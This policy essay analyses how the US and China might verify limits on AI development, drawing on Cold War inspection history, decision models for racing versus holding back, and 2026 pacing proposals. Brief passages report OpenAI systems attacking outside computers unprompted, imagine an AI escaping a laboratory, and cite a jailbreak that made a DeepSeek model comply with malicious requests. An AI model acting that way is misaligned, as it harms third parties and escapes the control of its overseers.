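The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how governments can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which remained legal. As Coe and Vaynman explain in an online appendix, the two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes, so American engineers developed a sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the container. Inspectors could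 tell which missile was leaving and learned little else about it.

### Missiles, microbes and data centres

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

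| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel plants: intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet missiles and space rockets still shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement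 to better satellites rather than to these changes in the rockets. Both probably helped, since analysts needed clear photographs and a way to tell the two kinds of rocket apart.

Dangerous microbes are invisible to the naked eye, and the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. To find out what it is making, inspectors might have to study a company's production methods or a government's defences against disease. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections.

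Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that political disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls also helped to end talks on adding inspections. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, say that after the Cold War the United States gave up a chance to have Russia's biological defence laboratories inspected, mainly to protect its own. By then it knew how large the Soviet programme had been.

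The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, even though the chemical industry is also spread throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the inspections to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but they describe biological weapons as similarly confined to specialised units. The technology alone therefore does not fully explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not.

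Daley places AI data centres between missiles and biology. A large data centre is a fixed installation that outsiders can see, like a silo, but it can serve many purposes, like a fermenter. The same chips may train a chatbot one month and analyse intelligence the next. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed size, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what work they are doing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

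Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic and put AI in the worst category, because an AI system's purpose is hidden in its code. They did not include AI among the 24 technologies they used to test their theory, so this is a prediction they did not test. They also have military AI systems in mind, whereas Daley considers only large training runs. Training runs are easier to observe, but monitoring them would reveal less about what a country does with the finished model.

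### What a refusal means

A country may also refuse inspections because it has no weapon and is afraid to reveal that. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small country that may try to build an advanced weapon. The big power may be a dove that never attacks an unarmed country, a hawk that attacks in any case, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small country is probably unarmed.

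Suppose there is a 50% chance that the big power is a dove, 40% that it is an opportunist and 10% that it is a hawk. An attack costs the small country 100, or 60 if it has the weapon. Trying to build one costs 8 and works half the time. If opportunists vary evenly in how much they would gain by attacking, the model gives these results:

| | Chance of attack if unarmed | Chance of attack if armed | How often the small country tries to build |
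|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows whether it is armed | 50% | 10% | Always |
| Nobody knows | 40% | 40% | Half the time |

If everyone knows whether the small country has a weapon, having one greatly reduces the chance of attack, so the country always tries to get one. A weapon nobody else can detect doesn't change the chance of attack and is useful only if war comes. Because doubt deters some attacks even when there is no weapon, the small country builds one less often.

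An armed country may also refuse inspections. In the model, a few governments are dangerous enough that they might pass weapons to terrorists, and a country that revealed a weapon could look like one of them. Armed and unarmed countries then both refuse, so a refusal doesn't reveal whether a country is armed. In another equilibrium, armed countries admit inspectors to show off their weapons and only unarmed ones refuse, so a refusal proves that a country has no weapon, the reverse of the usual inference.

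Demanding inspections can also backfire, because if the small country expects inspectors to expose its weakness, it has more reason to build the weapon before they arrive. But if the weapon is so expensive that the small country would not build it even under inspection, the big power gains nothing by tolerating doubt.

This reasoning applies less well to China or the United States than to a weak country that fears invasion. The two powers have nuclear weapons, so neither would invite an invasion by proving that it had no covert AI project. They are more likely to refuse inspections in order to protect other military and commercial secrets.

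A refusal should look less suspicious the more often innocent countries refuse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a covert AI project, and that a rival with one would refuse inspections 95% of the time. If innocent rivals refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise the probability of a covert project to 50%. If they refused 60% of the time, it would raise the probability to only about 8%.

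A state's refusal may also hide the proposer's own reluctance to be inspected. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not itself have accepted, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

### Three inspections or seven

In the test-ban talks, the American side wanted on-site inspections because seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. If a seismograph recorded a suspicious signal, inspectors would have to visit the place it came from. In recollections published by ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, a participant said that the United States would not accept any plan without such visits.

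A chronology in *Time* records the bargaining over inspections for a nuclear test ban. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the American demand had fallen to seven, and the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three. That April the United States and Britain suggested 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year, according to a press report headed *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

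The Soviet fear of spying had some basis. According to a 1963 American government paper quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets worried mainly that inspectors might find targets for an attack on their nuclear forces. The Soviet Union still had few intercontinental missiles, so it could not safely reveal where they were.

Suppose 20 tremors a year looked suspicious and one of them was a secret test. Inspecting three of them at random would give a 15% chance of finding the test, and inspecting seven would give a 35% chance. If the Soviet Union held one secret test a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one would be 56% with three inspections a year and 88% with seven. Scientists could not determine from these figures whether a 56% chance was enough.

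Nancy Gallagher argues in her history of nuclear verification, as Daley recounts, that instruments and geology limit what inspectors can detect, but politicians decide how much remaining risk is "adequate". One dispute was about muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method could work, but opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy to use and treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a cheat would lose if caught. Even President Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted.

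Coe and Vaynman think such domestic disputes matter less than Gallagher does. They argue that if inspections exposed no other secrets, governments could accept as many as the most sceptical politicians wanted. This would satisfy people who honestly doubted that inspectors could catch a cheat, but opponents who disliked the agreement for other reasons could keep asking for more inspections.

On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American and British negotiators then accepted a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The omission also let the superpowers continue developing weapons, and underground tests became routine,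 as the National Security Archive notes.

### How the problems feed one another

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. The agreement would not limit what either country built. Its purpose would be to give each some warning of the other's progress. Daley fears that it would set off a cycle:

1. Each country restricts what monitors can see because it fears spying.
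2. The monitors are then less sure that the other country is complying.
3. Opponents at home use the doubt to demand a stricter standard.
4. A stricter standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

AI could speed up the cycle because it improves spying as well as monitoring. An analyst could use it to work out when a laboratory would finish its next model by combining routine compliance reports with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements. A country also has to consider what a rival with better AI might learn in five years from records handed over today.

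Better monitoring does not always make agreement harder. In the earlier example with few other secrets, access had to be between 60% and 80%. If AI made each visit a fifth more likely to expose cheating, the minimum would fall to 50%. If it also doubled what inspectors learned about other secrets, the safe maximum would fall to 40% and agreement would be impossible. But if AI doubled both the chance of exposing cheating and what inspectors learned about other secrets, any access between 30% and 40% would work. Daley shows that better monitoring can prevent agreement, but does not show that this is likely.

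He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that let the inspected country check what the systems collect, keep and pass on. He also wants experts from both sides to test the equipment before negotiations begin. Scientists spent two decades doing this for a later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but AI is changing too fast to allow that much time.

Daley's proposal assumes that both countries care more about getting warning of a rival's progress than about being able to surprise that rival. A country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to share its progress, however well the proposed system protected its secrets.

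### Proofs that reveal only compliance

Cryptographers have found ways, known as zero-knowledge proofs, to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without saying which is which. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. A person who can see the difference will always know whether he swapped them, while someone who is bluffing has only about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. The friend ends up convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is which colour.

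A laboratory might prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without showing its data or code. Such a proof would serve the same purpose for AI as the sensor at the factory gate did for missiles. If it worked, the second condition in Coe and Vaynman's model would no longer be an obstacle.

Baker and colleagues suggest a less mathematical version of the idea, in which the two governments could build a small group of computers that they both guard. These computers would repeat a sample of a data centre's declared work and check that the results matched. Sensors measuring power use would show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. The method might work with existing chips, but it is not ready yet.

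These methods are much better at checking declared work than at finding undeclared sites. To rule out a covert project, inspectors would still have to track chips from the factory, interview staff or enter suspicious buildings, all of which can expose other secrets. Daley adds that cryptography does not settle how much risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

### Is AI unsuited to arms control?

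Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the whole project rests on a "category error". Arms control works by counting weapons and setting limits, they argue, but AI is a general-purpose tool. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and inspectors would see no change in the inventory. They also expect China to sign an agreement and break it while American courts held American companies to its terms. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips, chip-making equipment and expertise instead. (A note at the end of the article says that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that makes the case against inspection.)

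Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors could not police every use of a model, but an agreement could cover large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Although they describe current enforcement as leaky, their own plan depends on governments being able to control those chips. If the United States could track chips well enough to keep them from China, the same information would help inspectors check an agreement.

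Their distrust of China is more a reason to make inspections strict than to refuse them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a government does not need to trust its rival if it can detect cheating quickly and respond. It is harder to answer the objection that governments would not accept inspections strict enough to work. Vaynman and Volpe share that worry and suggest that governments agree on rules for how they use AI instead of rules for what they may build. Such rules would require less access to laboratories, but governments could respond only after someone had broken them, which would be too late if the first use of a secret system were decisive.

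## What should a state do when it cannot rule out a secret project?

A government that cannot inspect its rival still has to decide how fast to develop its own AI. Whether it should race depends on how much racing would help and what its downsides would be. A common argument, that the government must race because its rival may be racing in secret, gives a reason to fear the rival but omits both considerations.

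### The race-or-hold condition

Racing here means developing AI faster by accepting a higher risk of a serious accident. It pays if

p × r × L > a × K.

- p is the probability that the rival has a covert AI project.
- r is how far racing would cut the chance of losing to that project.
- L is the loss if the rival wins.
- a is the accident risk that racing adds.
- K is the cost of an accident.

Suppose that defeat and an accident would be equally bad. If a rival has a covert project, the government has a 30% chance of losing to it if it holds back and a 10% chance if it races. Racing also raises the risk of an accident by five percentage points, whether or not the project exists. If p is the probability that the project exists, racing lowers the chance of defeat by p × 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 25%.

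In the first Bayesian example, a government began with a 5% suspicion. On these numbers, that is far too low to justify racing, but a warning that raised the probability to 30% would justify it. If concealment were better, so that the same warning raised the probability only to 21%, the government should still not race.

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Number changed | Value that favours racing | Threshold for p | Value that favours holding back | Threshold for p |
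|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added accident risk (5%) | 1% | 5% | 15% | 75% |
| Chance of losing if it races (10%) | 0% | 17% | 25% | 100% |
| Chance of losing if it holds back (30%) | 60% | 10% | 15% | 100% |
| Cost of an accident compared with defeat (equal) | Half | 13% | Four times | 100% |

At a threshold of 100%, racing is not worthwhile even if the government is certain that the project exists, so better intelligence about the rival would not change its decision.

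Doubling a or K doubles the threshold, and doubling r or L halves it, so the formula is equally sensitive to proportional changes in all four. In practice, the most important factor is how bad an accident would be compared with defeat, because people disagree about it so widely. Someone who thinks an accident could kill everyone might consider it 20 times as bad as defeat. If r is 20 percentage points, that person would race only if racing added less than one percentage point of accident risk, however strong the evidence of a covert project. A person who dismisses such accidents as fantasy would race on the slightest suspicion of a covert project.

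The benefit of racing is also easy to overestimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would slow American companies so little that it is uncertain whether they would help or hurt America in the race. If abandoning them cut the chance of losing from 30% to 29%, racing would be worthwhile only if it added less than one percentage point of accident risk.

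Holding back may also slow the rival. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason to slow American companies, since Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on. If this effect meant that a state holding back had a 20% chance of losing instead of 30%, the threshold would rise to 50%. The effect could be large for a covert project, which would gain far more from leaks than from its own research, according to the estimates made for Plan A.

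Racing can also lead a rival to start the very project the state feared. If p is 30%, the expected loss is 8 for racing and 9 for holding back, so racing is slightly better. But if racing frightened the rival enough to raise p above 40%, holding back would have been better.

### Three ways to decide

The condition above tells a government to minimise its expected loss. Other decision rules can give different answers on the same numbers.

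| | Expected loss without a covert project | Expected loss with one |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 | 15 |
| Hold back | 0 | 30 |

A government that plans for the worst case compares 15 with 30 and races. It ignores how likely the project is, so in effect it treats the project as certain. Robert McNamara used this reasoning to defend the American missile build-up. Vice-President Dick Cheney applied the same reasoning in 2001 to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said the government had to treat that chance "as a certainty in terms of our response".

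The economist John Harsanyi, who defended maximising expected value, objected in 1975 that someone who always planned for the worst could never cross a street. The rule also depends on which worst case the planner has in mind. If an accident would be worse than defeat, and only racing could cause an accident, a government that plans for the worst outcome should not race.

Expected value avoids these problems but requires a probability. Two competent analysts might put it at 20% and 30%, and if the threshold is 25%, they would recommend opposite policies. A government may not have enough evidence to choose between them.

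Minimising the maximum regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, requires no probability estimate. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice for the facts as they turn out. If the government races and no project exists, its regret is 5. If it holds back and the project exists, its regret is 30 − 15 = 15. Racing has the smaller maximum regret, so a government following this rule would also race. With only these two choices, the rule always gives the same answer as expected value with p at 50%.

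| Rule | Probability it amounts to assuming | If racing adds 5% accident risk | If racing adds 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the worst case | 100% | Race | Race |
| Minimise regret | 50% | Race | Hold back |
| Maximise expected value | The best estimate | Race if p is above 25% | Race if p is above 60% |

A third option, taking precautions against a covert project, can change the result. Suppose the precautions bring a certain loss of 1, add no accident risk and cut the chance of losing to a covert project from 30% to 18%. Their expected loss is 1 without a project and 19 with one, so their largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for racing. They also have the best expected value when p is between about 8% and 50%, though a worst-case planner would still race. For a government with a moderate suspicion, the important question may therefore be whether such precautions are available for so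 small a loss.

### Options between racing and trusting

| Option | Unknown it reduces | How a rival may read it |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligence | Whether a project exists, its size and its progress | Theft of research, or a search for targets |
| Better defences | Whether success would be decisive | Protection, or preparation to attack without fear of retaliation |
| A protected lead | Size, if chip controls come with good sales records | An attempt to keep it weak |
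| Readiness to resume quickly | None | Preparation to break an agreement |
| Reciprocal warning | Perhaps progress, if reports are honest | Reassurance, or a way to mislead |

Intelligence is worth most to a government whose estimate is close to its threshold. At p = 25%, racing and holding back both have an expected loss of 7.5, and learning the truth would halve it, because the government would race only when it needed to. A more realistic source is worth much less. In the first Bayesian example, a government that raced only after a warning would cut its expected loss from 1.5 to 1.4, because losses from racing after false warnings would cancel most of the benefit.

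The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI development and to find ways of monitoring other countries' computing power without their permission. Eric Drexler points out in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that secrecy inside a government also stops its own policy analysts from reliably judging its classified claims. Extra intelligence would be less useful if the people deciding whether to race could not check it.

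Defences are useful even if nobody finds the project. If better protection halved the loss from a rival's success, the threshold for racing would rise from 25% to 50%. IFP recommends spending on cybersecurity and on defences against biological attack, which would also help against criminals and natural epidemics. AI can already help with this work. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Firefox developers with access to the company's Mythos model fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But an attacker could use a similar model to find such bugs first.

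A rival has little reason to fear a patched web browser or a stock of vaccines, but it does have reason to fear a shield against nuclear missiles, which could let its owner attack without suffering much retaliation.

A protected lead gives a state time to react if it has underestimated its rival. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. IFP also wants American officials to track where companies sell American chips, which would improve estimates of how large a covert project could be. But the controls give Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle chips, and smuggled chips are the hardest to count.

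A state could slow its research but keep the staff, chips and plans it would need to speed up again quickly. How much this helps depends on how long the restart takes. In the earlier example, a rival that raced undetected for six months gained a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. If the other side then needed another three months to return to full speed, the lead would grow to four and a half months.

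The nuclear powers learned the value of being ready to resume during an informal pause in testing that began in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests in September 1961 with a large series it had prepared in advance, and the United States did not resume its own until the following April. When the Senate considered the partial test ban in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support depend partly on keeping the ability to resume promptly. In an AI slowdown, however, a rival that saw thousands of idle chips and a laboratory on standby might reasonably suspect a plan to cheat. Using the chips for public services would look less threatening and also earn money.

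Rival states can also warn each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for handling such incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and attacked computers abroad, a quick message might stop the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. The channel would do much less to expose a covert project, because a government hiding one could choose not to mention it.

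Drexler warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Combining several of these options makes that more likely, because a state that expands its spying, tightens chip controls and hardens its networks at once may look much like one preparing to race.

### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, so that safety work can keep up. According to IFP, the letter is based on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace development is a good response. A government could develop the tools the signatories asked for without slowing down yet.

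IFP found some evidence for the first claim and less for the other two. It cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's own tests suggested that AI progress had sped up with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Faster automation matters for the race-or-hold condition because it could raise both the accident risk and the advantage of a hidden project.

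Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long taken the risk of losing to China seriously. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". But his view of the risk of accidents changed. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's systems had attacked outside computers, including Hugging Face's, without anyone asking them to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

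That would be a terrible accident, but most governments would still prefer it to permanent domination by a rival. To justify giving up a lot of speed, Amodei must also claim that the possible damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful. He does claim this, though nobody can yet measure how fast the damage would grow.

His September plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees.
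2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. This could reduce foreigners' doubts about the company if they trust the evaluators, but evaluators cannot report on a laboratory that has not let them in.

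In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep export controls on chips. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one. It also reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

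A 90-day wait is about as long as the best public Chinese model's lag behind its American rivals in December 2026. It would probably delay progress by less than 90 days, since researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A three-month lead is too short for that unless China slows too, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for could be enough, so his plan to slow down depends heavily on staying ahead.

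IFP proposes a more conditional form of pacing. The government would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and would encourage any company that crossed such a threshold to move staff and chips into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. IFP's 23 recommendations are meant to be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear, which is close to minimising regret. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, prizes for verification technology, and a data centre built to show that outsiders can fully verify what happens inside.

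These preparations would be useful whether or not China has a covert project. Crossing a threshold would create a harder choice, because the American government would know what its own companies were doing but might not know whether a Chinese laboratory had gone further. IFP proposes extending the American lead and using talks with China to prepare joint guidelines and verification. Success in extending the lead could make the talks harder if China saw the tighter controls as an effort to hold it back permanently.

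### The case for leading first

Supporters of putting American leadership first can argue that racing now will make AI safer later. "The Free World Must Prevail", from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that every month of lead matters for safety because the greatest risks would come in a tight race. A state that is well ahead has time to stop and fix a dangerous model. On this view, racing might lower the total accident risk, so *a* in the condition would be negative and racing would be worthwhile even if no covert project existed.

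Anthropic adds that a Chinese lead could itself be dangerous. It reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories published any safety test results in 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also expects a large American lead to make safety talks with China more productive.

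This argument works only if the leader eventually uses its lead to slow down. A government that cannot rule out a covert project may never feel far enough ahead to do so, since a lead over China's public laboratories might not be a lead over its secret ones. Leaders can also treat a comfortable lead as a reason to keep going. President Trump said in September that the United States would not put "brakes" on AI because it was far ahead of China and he intended to keep it that way. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also rejected working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

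Trump compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes", which implies that he considers the added accident risk very small. If he is right, even a slight suspicion of a covert project would justify racing. He has also said that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). This assumes that the danger comes mainly from who owns the most powerful AI, and less from whether anyone can control it.

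Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Drexler thinks a state that believed it was losing might take extreme measures. In one of his examples, a nuclear power explodes a weapon high above the Earth, and the electromagnetic pulse destroys data centres across hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. Its leaders might gamble that the victim would reply in kind rather than attack cities.

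### The case for cooperating because nobody is sure

Drexler thinks the same uncertainty should instead push both sides towards arrangements that leave each secure whoever turns out to be ahead. A government cannot be confident of winning a race if it cannot know what its rival has built or stolen, or how new weapons would perform in war.

He suggests that states could begin with joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive technology, which he calls "zero-regret options", without first giving up their present advantages. They might keep competing in most military fields until AI could design and build defensive weapons on a large scale, and then change course. He expects better software security and more selective ways of sharing information to arrive before then, which should make verification easier.

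The first steps carry more risk of regret than Drexler suggests. Work on verification can show a rival what inspectors are able to detect, and a state could take part while running a covert project. His argument also depends on leaders recognising how uncertain they are. A president who believes his country is ahead "by a lot" has less reason to settle for security without victory. The case for the preparatory work is stronger than the case for an early agreement to limit AI, since a government that helped to design a sensor would have lost little if it later discovered a rival's covert project.

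### Washington and Beijing in November

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

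The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such a promise could reduce the danger that a machine's false alarm starts a war. But it does not limit how powerful an AI system either country trains, and neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping it.

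Xinhua's official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says China and the United States agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Such a plan could one day include notice of large training runs or visits to data centres. For now, the two governments are also competing over the chips that inspectors would count on those visits. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the summit, and that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. The leaders still made modest promises about AI despite the restrictions, but opening secret laboratories to each other would require much more trust.
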